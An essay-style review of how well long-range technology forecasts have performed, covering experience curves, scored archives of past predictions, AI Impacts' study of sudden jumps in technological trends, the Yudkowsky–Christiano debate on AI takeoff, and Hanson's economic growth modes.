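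A new technology may also have too short a record to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes one possible solution, from a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues. According to the paper, they asked experts to rate how complex a design was and how much each installation had to be customized, then used the rates at which costs had fallen for similar technologies. The resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent for solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. This suggests that experts may be more useful for choosing a reference class than for estimating a price, though the test covered only three technologies, all of which survived.

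A forecaster still has to decide what counts as the same technology. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolyzers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A forecaster can assume that makers of every design learn from one another's production, or that each design or region learns mostly from its own. Both assumptions are defensible, and they can lead to very different forecasts even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of production. This disagreement is a milder version of reference class tennis, because both sides agree on what they are measuring and will eventually see the actual cost.

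### Breaks and consequences

Most of the series were also weak tests of the trend. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested, 39 were chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it predates the oil shock of 1973, which raised the cost of making many of these products. Farmer and Lafond point out that some of their series contain breaks and that their measured errors reflect them. The method can therefore handle breaks about as large and frequent as those in the database, but this does not help us estimate the effect of a larger one.

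Over longer periods, the rate of improvement in computing has increased, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

*The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), a post on LessWrong, contrasts Moore's law with longer patterns such as Hanson's series of growth modes. Its author trusts Moore's law because it has decades of data behind it, even without a convincing explanation, but thinks the longer patterns could easily be coincidences because they rest on so few points. The error formula supports this caution. When K has to be estimated from only three past changes, the expected squared error relative to that estimate is infinite. Farmer and Lafond's tests therefore support forecasts from long yearly series, but provide no evidence for a trend through a handful of historical transitions.

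A correct price forecast also leaves out most of what people want to know about a radical technology. The cost of solar electricity depends on storage, installation and interest rates as well as on the price of modules. Terzi and Nicoli note that SpaceX carries about 75 percent of the world's payload and could keep its launch prices high while the cost of its rockets falls.

The gap between predicting a technology's price and predicting its effects widens when people invent new uses for it. The cost of a transistor fell by a factor of roughly 100 million over the 38 years in the database. Someone who had predicted that fall exactly would have known that computing would become extremely cheap, but the price series contained nothing about the internet or smartphones, or about which jobs they would change. People who extrapolate AI benchmark scores face the same difficulty, because they also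 have to work out what a system with a given score could do.

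## Old technology forecasts scored after the fact

Old predictions of inventions often cover how people would use a technology, which price series do not. Several researchers have checked long lists of these predictions to count how many came true. The share ranges from 3 percent for one famous futurist to 76 percent for a set of military forecasts. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers chose and graded the predictions.

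### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel score the whole list, which avoided selecting only the famous hits or misses.

In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45 percent of the forecasts passed, meaning their average rating was "Okay" or better. The panel gave some of its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive business use of computers, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list and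 found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000. Another 25 percent came close, so a lenient grader could have reported 74 percent.

Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than either result would justify. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, some of which they would have backed at odds of up to five to one, or 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they must have thought the first hundred likelier still. Suppose they gave each one a probability of 0.9, and a skeptic gave each one 0.1. With 45 percent coming true, their Brier scores would be:

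Kahn and Wiener: 0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Skeptic: 0.45 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.37

Both have worse Brier scores than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. The list is good evidence against Kahn and Wiener's confidence, but blanket doubt about ambitious technology would also have done badly.

About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, a much higher share than in any other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967, and he advises forecasters to look for similar trends today. But it is hard to know which trends will last. The economist John Kay points out that someone who projected the past pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics.

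### Forecasts from official and industry reports

The US Department of Defense wanted to know which technology forecasting methods to trust, so consultants at the Tauri Group scored forecasts for it. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) puts the sample at 310 verified forecasts, which a follow-up project raised to 1,055.

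The consultants counted a forecast as successful if the error was at most 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this test, but only 14 percent of longer ones did.

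Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker where Muehlhauser worked, then paid for a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead. It chose 17 reports that it judged rigorous and relevant to its work, 16 of which contained original forecasts. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects (Mullins 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). They could verify 435, of which 152, or 35 percent, succeeded under the same 30 percent rule. For technology forecasts alone, the success rate was 37 percent.

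Surprisingly, the success rate hardly changed with distance. It was 34 percent at ten years and 36 percent beyond twenty. But the rule allows a larger error for a longer forecast, which also makes a lucky guess more likely. Mullins estimates the chance of a lucky guess by assuming that the event could happen in any of 59 years with equal probability. By that formula, the chance is:

10 years ahead: (1 + 2 × 0.3 × 10) / 59 = 0.12

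33 years ahead: (1 + 2 × 0.3 × 33) / 59 = 0.35

The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones did little or no better. Mullins compared every forecast with a single rate of 21 percent, which hides this decline. The 59-year period is also fairly arbitrary, and Muehlhauser finds the random-guess comparisons in both studies unconvincing.

### Military technology in 2020

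Kott and Perconti, who both held senior positions at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts about warfare in 2020 from five works from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They left out vague statements and anything purely about naval or air operations, leaving 81 forecasts. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

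Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts they felt qualified to judge on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). The average rating was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technologies averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

This is far above the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but the Army's test was much easier to pass. A technology counted if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had completed and tested a working system, offered it for sale or put it into experimental use. A weapon would pass even if no army wanted it or it arrived twenty years early. Kott and Perconti chose this rule so that the absence of a war or a buyer would not count against a forecast about technology. The rule is sensible for planning research, but it leaves out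 adoption, which matters a great deal for forecasting how a technology will change society.

They also admit that they did not count technologies that arrived without any of the forecasters mentioning them, a more serious limitation that applies to the other archives too. A hit rate is the share of predicted events that happened. The share of important events that somebody predicted could be far lower, and that number matters more to someone worried about being surprised by radical change.

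### Science fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. People often replied that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future, so he asked a group called Arb Research to score the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they are known as the genre's "Big Three", and they had become famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

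As Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains, Arb collected about a third of the writers' nonfiction, extracted the predictions that involved technology and hired contractors to score them. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 3 meant speculative but on trend, a 4 meant above trend or oddly detailed, and a 5 meant "prescient, no trend to go off". These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

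| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Correct among difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

The percentages leave out 69 predictions that the scorers considered ambiguous or near misses. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. The difficulty ratings are also suspect, because it is hard to call a prediction "prescient" without knowing that it came true. Clarke's difficult predictions did better than his others, which may reflect hindsight in the ratings or just chance in a small sample.

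Karnofsky found Asimov's forecasts impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between, and concluded that the overall record was "fine". Leech (2022) similarly concludes in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

The programmer Dan Luu found much lower accuracy. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent, Michio Kaku at 3 percent and Patrick Dixon at 10 percent. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague, too few or too distant to score meaningfully.

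Differences in grading explain part of the disagreement. Luu scored Kurzweil on a Wikipedia list of predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited as showing 86 percent accuracy. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Among the predictions for 2009, about as many were true or partly true as were false, but among those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true or partly true ones by almost three to one. Leniency also matters in Luu's scoring of the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 4.5 out of 9 for his predictions as written but would have got 7 or 8 if Luu had given credit for the right general direction.

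The forecasters also differed. Luu's futurists had made their names with bold claims about the future. Several expected rapid growth in almost everything, while Clarke's correct predictions were often that progress would not be very exciting.

Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether a reasonably thoughtful person can make nonobvious long-range predictions that sometimes come true, so he deliberately ignored how confident the forecasters were. Being right nearly half the time is encouraging for that purpose. Luu wanted to know whose methods he could trust, which rules out a forecaster who sounds certain and is usually wrong, even if the successes are interesting.

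Most of these problems don't undermine Karnofsky's conclusion because it is modest, though he admits that "fine" is a judgment call not based on any benchmark. He adds that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the three writers' guesses because people have put much more work into them. That may be true, but these data can't show it, since the writers seldom gave any reasoning and nobody compared careful forecasts with casual ones.

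### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser searched for archives like these, commissioned one himself, and concluded in 2019 that it was hard to learn much from them. He gave seven reasons:

- Forecasters often state long-range predictions too vaguely for anyone to judge.
- The information needed to check a precise prediction may be missing or unreliable.
- Forecasters rarely give probabilities.
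- There is usually no baseline for comparison.
- Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate.
- Few studies can show what made some forecasts better than others.
- Past forecasting exercises may differ too much from the forecasts people want to make now.

A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to judge, but a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is too vague. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it could only beat people at chess.

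His precise examples mostly extend existing statistics, such as fuel efficiency or employment, while his vague ones more often describe something new. Researchers must discard vague forecasts, so they probably discard a larger share of the radical forecasts than of the others.

Every hit rate in these archives is hard to interpret without a baseline for how predictable the events were. Anyone can score well by predicting only things that are nearly certain, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. A success rate of 45 percent would be remarkable for events that informed people had given a one-in-twenty chance, but poor for events that everyone expected. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the same time, or with a simple extension of the previous trend, but usually neither is available.

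One small study that Kott and Perconti describe has something close to a baseline. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, although a rule of "no change" might have done as well.

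Researchers can also lose information when they process the forecasts. Mullins's rules treated a probability of 60 percent or more as a forecast that the event would happen and 40 percent or less as a forecast that it would not, and excluded anything in between. These results therefore can't be turned into Brier scores, even when the original forecasts included probabilities.

### Precedent or mechanism?

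The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky calls for a comparison that none of these researchers set out to make, between forecasts that argued from precedent and forecasts that argued from causes. The nearest substitute is the method recorded for each forecast. These are Mullins's figures, excluding outliers and two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each:

| Method | Forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at all | Average error in years, if it happened |
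|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 |

Trend forecasts, the closest thing here to an outside view, clearly beat expert opinion. Models, which usually represent causes in some way, succeeded less often than quantitative trends, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the models' average error was slightly smaller.

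Fye and colleagues also found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. In their sample, experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's figures contradict the finding about experts, since expert forecasts came true about half as often as trend forecasts.

The comparison is much weaker than it looks in the table, because almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The quantitative trend forecasts came from three reports with very different results. NASA's forecasts about space succeeded 68 percent of the time, the United Nations' forecasts about urban and rural population 43 percent, and its food agency's forecasts about agriculture 20 percent. With so few reports, we can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of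 the subject and the forecasters' skill. Mullins also tried to predict accuracy from method, subject, time span and other attributes together, and found no model that worked.

Nobody in these samples appears to have used reference class forecasting, so the figures are no test of it.

Sorting the forecasts by argument would require going back to the original documents, because the researchers removed much of the reasoning. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "Because of X, Y will happen" as impossible to verify. Kott and Perconti turned conditional statements into plain assertions. For example, a statement that a weapon would be possible if a line of research succeeded became a statement that the weapon would exist. *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a forum post, describes work on automating parts of Arb's method so that researchers can score many more people.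 Automation still can't recover arguments that the forecasters never wrote down.

Luu read the forecasters' reasoning and found that the inaccurate futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything, understand their subjects superficially and ignore their past mistakes. The accurate forecasters knew their fields in depth and studied their errors. He noticed that this agrees with Tetlock's findings, which he had avoided reading until his essay was nearly finished.

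Luu's account counts against extending trends without understanding them. Kurzweil predicted ever faster growth in computer performance from the shape of a curve, at a time when, Luu recalls, even undergraduates were learning why the usual gains from smaller transistors would soon end. This need not conflict with the good record of trend forecasts in Mullins's study, because Kurzweil did not simply extend the data. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year. The actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and extending that trend would have given a much less dramatic and more accurate forecast.

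Luu's evidence for the good habits is weaker than his evidence against the bad ones. None of the futurists on the Wikipedia list did well, so he chose the accurate forecasters from memory, knowing they had been right. Yegge and a group of Microsoft executives were mostly predicting the near future of their own industry, and the executives also had unusually good information about it.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly waited for people to make extreme claims and bet against them. This is close to an outside view, and it evidently works. But as Luu points out, someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

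### How radical forecasts fared

The archives contain dozens of forecasts of radical change, but nobody has separated them from the rest and scored them all by the same rule. The easily identified ones mostly failed. Alvin Toffler expected people to colonize the ocean long before 2000. The physicist Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010, and Kurzweil's 2001 forecast implied unlimited life expectancy by 2011. Heinlein got one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

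The clearest successes were in communication. In 1964 Clarke predicted that, perhaps within fifty years, satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location. The same year, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their phone screens.

These examples are an unsystematic version of the dataset that Hanson proposed in 2005. They suggest that a bold prediction with a date attached is more likely to fail than to succeed, but they do not give a usable rate. Of the difficult predictions by Arb's three writers, 25 out of 62 (40 percent) came true. Among those that concerned technology itself and had a definite date, 11 out of 18 (61 percent) did. Many of these were rated "difficult" because they were oddly detailed, not because they described a radical change.

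The failures are also not fully independent. O'Neill's colonies and many of Heinlein's predictions depended on rapid progress in space travel, and Clarke's plan for extracting metals from seawater depended on cheap fusion power. When an expected advance like these doesn't happen, many predictions fail together. Similarly, many of the successes depended on electronics continuing to improve.

Most of these forecasts concern particular inventions, such as a new weapon or a better telephone, rather than a change in the rate of invention, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. Kurzweil and Toffler did predict a general acceleration, and their record is a reason to doubt such predictions when they have near dates. But two writers who extrapolated in much the same way are a very small sample. The 1964 forecast of high-IQ machines would have been a more direct test of predictions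 about AI, but no one specified what it meant.

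## Sudden jumps in technological trends

Archives of old forecasts contain only events that somebody predicted, so researchers can't use them to count how often a trend broke without warning. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, instead searched the records of technologies for breaks, whether or not anyone had expected them. They wanted a baseline for how likely AI is to advance in a sudden leap. Their main results are in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020).

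### Years of progress made at once

AI Impacts calls an advance far above the earlier trend a discontinuity and measures its size in years. To calculate the size, the researchers divide the improvement since the last record by the previous yearly rate of improvement, then subtract the years that passed since that record. They count results of at least ten years and call those of at least a hundred years large. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once does not count, because the hundred years that passed are subtracted.

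The atomic bomb caused one of the largest jumps. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the year 800, and the best chemical explosive scored 1.85 in 1942. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500. The researchers treated progress as exponential, so the calculation uses natural logarithms:

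Earlier yearly rate: ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142 years = 0.001146

Size of the advance: ln(4,500 / 1.85) = 7.797

Years of progress: 7.797 / 0.001146 ≈ 6,800

Subtracting the three years since 1942 hardly changes the result, which AI Impacts rounds to 7,000 years. But the number depends heavily on the assumed trend. If explosives had been improving by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the same figures would give 3.8 million years, though the bomb was far off the trend under either assumption.

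The size of a jump in years also depends heavily on how fast the earlier record was rising. The Washington Monument counts as a jump of more than a hundred years, although it was only about 6 percent taller than the medieval cathedral that held the previous record. If a technology's performance instead doubles every two years, a hundred-year jump requires an improvement by a factor of 2^50, about a quadrillion. Researchers who use this threshold will therefore miss most breaks in a trend as fast as that of computer chips.

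### Ten events in 38 trends

The team examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, chess programs and deaths from syphilis. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Many were unsurprising, because the earlier record was too short or erratic to show where the next point should fall. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called those that did "robust". Ten events caused large, robust jumps:

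| Event | What improved | Earlier record | New record | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height | 13 m | 62.5 m | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship displacement | 6,100 tons | 32,200 tons | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 455 knots | 35,000 knots | 1,335 |
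| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 17 km | 42 km | 227 |
| Nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 1,850 ft | 3,500 ft | 132 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 1.85 | 4,500 | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 288 knots | 10,000 knots | 500 |
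| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 35 K | 93 K | 140 |

Some events broke more than one trend, so these ten account for 14 jumps in 12 of the trends. AI Impacts calculated an average rate of 0.001 such jumps per trend per year. If the risk is constant, a trend has about a 2 percent chance of at least one large, robust jump in 20 years, so a forecast that it will continue without one should be wrong about 2 percent of the time. However, the average includes long stretches of ancient history, and 11 of the 14 jumps came after 1800. Those 11 would imply a rate of 0.0013 if all 38 trends covered the whole period from 1800 to 2020, but many cover much less of it, so the actual rate since 1800 is higher.

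Only 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust jumps, but on average they supplied 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Brier scores barely separate a forecaster who has never considered such jumps from one who knows exactly how common they are. Someone who gives every new data point a zero chance of being a jump of this kind scores 0.0140, while someone who always gives the correct 1.4 percent scores 0.0138.

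Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a jump often marked the start of a faster trend. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year and then by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are clear exceptions. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, and shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern*.

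### Trends chosen because they looked likely to jump

The researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They left about fifty unexamined or unfinished, often for lack of data.

AI Impacts says that its sample is heavily skewed toward large jumps and treats the frequency it found as only a loose upper bound. The researchers wanted to learn how easy such jumps are to find and where they tend to occur, and they thought good data were too scarce for a proper sample. They also say they may have missed some jumps because they examined some trends only over short periods, which would make the frequency too low.

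Their estimate of how common large jumps are also rose as they searched. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had described jumps of more than ten years as rare, with about five verified examples. Grace had thought they were rare partly because many suggested examples turned out not to be jumps. The team later found many jumps where it was not particularly looking, and she concluded that jumps were more common than she had believed.

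*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, examines 50 technologies that its author expected to be a roughly random selection. Between 8 and 24 percent of them had big jumps, and a technology that ever had a jump had about a 1 percent chance of one in any given year. Multiplying these figures gives 0.08 to 0.24 percent a year for a typical technology, which includes AI Impacts' estimate of 0.1 percent. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the author judged jumps from each technology's general history, so the two projects may have counted different things.

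The choice of what to measure can also make a jump disappear. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The atomic bomb was a huge advance in explosive power per pound, but not clearly an advance in cost. AI Impacts estimates that building one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT. Including the cost of developing the first bombs raises the figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

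AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people work hard to find small improvements in them. It recommends finding such measures to avoid surprises. That advice is reasonable for predicting a budget, but a general in 1940 with a perfect forecast of cost per ton would still not have known that a single aircraft could soon destroy a city.

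The estimated size of a jump depends on which trend the researcher fits to the earlier data, especially when those data are sparse or curved. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. Warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. But the hyperbola also implied unlimited ship size by the late 1860s, so it was hardly a better guide to later ship sizes. The estimate that the first telegraph was 2,085 years early assumes that ships had been gaining a fixed number of knots each year. By a rough calculation, an exponential trend through the same figures gives about 200 years.

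Grace acknowledges that much of the data is unreliable and expects further checking to change many details, but she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events. That seems fair for jumps as large as the atomic bomb, but it means the rate of 0.001 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Could anyone have predicted which trends would break?

Forecasters can use a frequency like this to decide how much to doubt trends in general, but not to identify which trends to doubt. Grace found that all ten trends that sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential had jumps, compared with about half of the 20 that kept a consistent shape. But a jump can itself make a trend's shape look inconsistent, and nobody has tested whether the inconsistency was visible before the jumps, so forecasters can't yet rely on it as a warning sign.

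In several cases, people could have foreseen the jump by watching a different trend. Someone who extrapolated only from ocean liners would have missed the jump in the record for crossing the Atlantic, but airplanes were already getting faster and flying farther. They could not affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop, and by then they were much faster than ships. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight and suspended the offer during the First World War, so some people evidently thought it might soon be possible.

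Predicting the missile's jump in speed also required a little physics. An unpowered projectile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the shortest stretch of the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace argues that someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted that the speed record would jump once rockets had the range. The argument is a good example of an inside view that relies on trends, but Grace constructed it after the jump and does not cite anyone who made the forecast.

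Engineers already used telegraphs on land, so they knew that a working transatlantic cable would carry messages much faster than a ship. But the first cable failed within weeks, the public lost confidence, and the project's leader, Cyrus Field, could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. After so many failures, it was reasonable to doubt that the next cable would work. However, a cable with a low chance of working could still produce an enormous jump in speed if it succeeded.

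The physicist Leo Szilard made the best-known forecast of a jump based on its mechanism. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", because experiments on splitting them used more energy on average than they released. After reading a newspaper report of his speech, Szilard reasoned that if an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself. He patented the idea in 1934 but did not know which element would work. Physicists did not establish until 1939 that uranium released enough neutrons.

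Szilard's reasoning did better than Rutherford's extrapolation from existing experiments. But Szilard's forecast depended on an element not yet identified, and it had no date. People also remember it because it came true. To know how often such reasoning succeeded, we would need a list of the other speculative mechanisms physicists proposed in the 1930s.

AI Impacts reports that even a few years before the first atomic bombs, physicists generally did not think them possible. Its *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that by the time people discovered a bomb was feasible, it was already worth building. That left little time for a trend to form. A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a follow-up to the project, argues that forecasters should have compared the mass of uranium with the masses of the lighter atoms it splits into. The difference shows how much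 energy fission releases, which forecasters could not have learned from the history of explosives. They could have used it to work out the size of the jump, but not its date.

The history of superconductors shows the risk of forecasting from mechanism alone. Physicists understood a theory published in 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a material that superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year another did so above 90 K. Extrapolating the 1911–1973 trend in record temperatures would have predicted 30 K by about 1995. That forecast was far too low, but it was less wrong than the supposed limit.

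### Finding forerunners afterwards

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI's effects to grow more gradually than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky argued that after any sudden advance, somebody can look back and find earlier systems that seem to have led up to it. For example, before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was one that almost did, but only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first airplane, but none that flew 80 percent slower.

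The reactor shows how a small change in a cause can have a large effect. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If the multiplier is 1.001, the number grows by about the same factor. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this threshold at a multiplier of 1 is separate from the jump in explosive power, which came from atomic nuclei storing much more energy than chemical bonds.

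In another exchange about the same problem, a reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued that people can make any history look smooth, even one in which an AI rapidly improves itself, if they may choose the measure and the time window afterwards. The post's author replied that he was describing what usually happens, not a law. He considered nuclear weapons a real exception and thought they should make people more worried about AI.

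Christiano based his case for gradual change on investment incentives rather than on forerunners found in hindsight. He argued that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone else can build a slightly worse one that would already be worth a great deal. Companies would therefore invest heavily and make the easy improvements early, leaving little room for a sudden leap. He expected larger jumps in areas that had received little investment. He thought this explained why DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, could move a few years ahead of the trend in a field where individual programmers had previously driven progress.

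Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95 percent of the technology may have far less than 10 percent of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but no space program. Christiano thought this comparison was misleading because evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, and features that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. But AI developers would be trying to make their systems useful.

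AI Impacts' data give this argument some support. The 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years of progress, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The steady price trends in the Performance Curve Database also fit the argument, since manufacturers try hard to cut costs. However, only three of AI Impacts' trends measured something close to a technology's overall value. They showed no jumps, but their data were so poor that Grace thinks the team could have missed some.

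Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky could not claim events had proved him right unless he said beforehand what he expected. They discussed a bet on income from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program. Smooth exponential growth would favor Christiano, and a more jagged rise would favor Yudkowsky. Both saw problems with the bet. Programmers might adopt Codex slowly even if its abilities jumped, and competition could hold down its income even as it became much more useful.

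## World output and population over thousands of years

Farming and the Industrial Revolution made the world economy grow faster, so people who expect radical change often cite them as precedents. Estimates of world population and output are the only long series that contain both. The atomic bomb broke a trend that had lasted more than a thousand years, but it did not speed up world economic growth. Researchers have used the same few dozen population and output numbers to argue that growth will stay roughly steady, that it will jump to a much faster rate, and that it will keep accelerating until the equation no longer gives a finite value.

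### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided the last two million years into modes, periods in which output doubles at a regular interval. He worked from a series of world output by DeLong (1998), replacing its oldest figures with newer estimates of prehistoric population. His preferred version has three modes, and he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier one:

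| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would be faster than industry by one of the same ratios:

6.3 years / 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks

6.3 years / 152 ≈ 2.2 weeks

6.3 years / 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

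Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate, but three ratios can't justify much precision. As a rough calculation, suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent draws from one normal distribution. The 95 percent range for the next doubling time is then about 3 days to 8 weeks, which is fairly narrow because the three ratios happen to be close together. But one of them compares the doubling time of an economy with that of animals' brain size. Without that ratio, the range is 50 minutes to 12 years, which includes doubling times longer than industry's.

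The result also depends heavily on the number of modes, and so on whether the Industrial Revolution counts as one transition or two. Hanson tried another version that adds together four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. The last two ratios between successive doubling times are about 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years, depending on which past ratio recurs. The same rough calculation gives a 95 percent range from three hours to 440 years.

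In another version of the paper, Hanson wrote, more fairly, that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. The pattern gives even less support to his dates for the next growth mode. If industry lasted through as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before he finished revising the paper. Using the number of doublings in brain size instead gave 2072.

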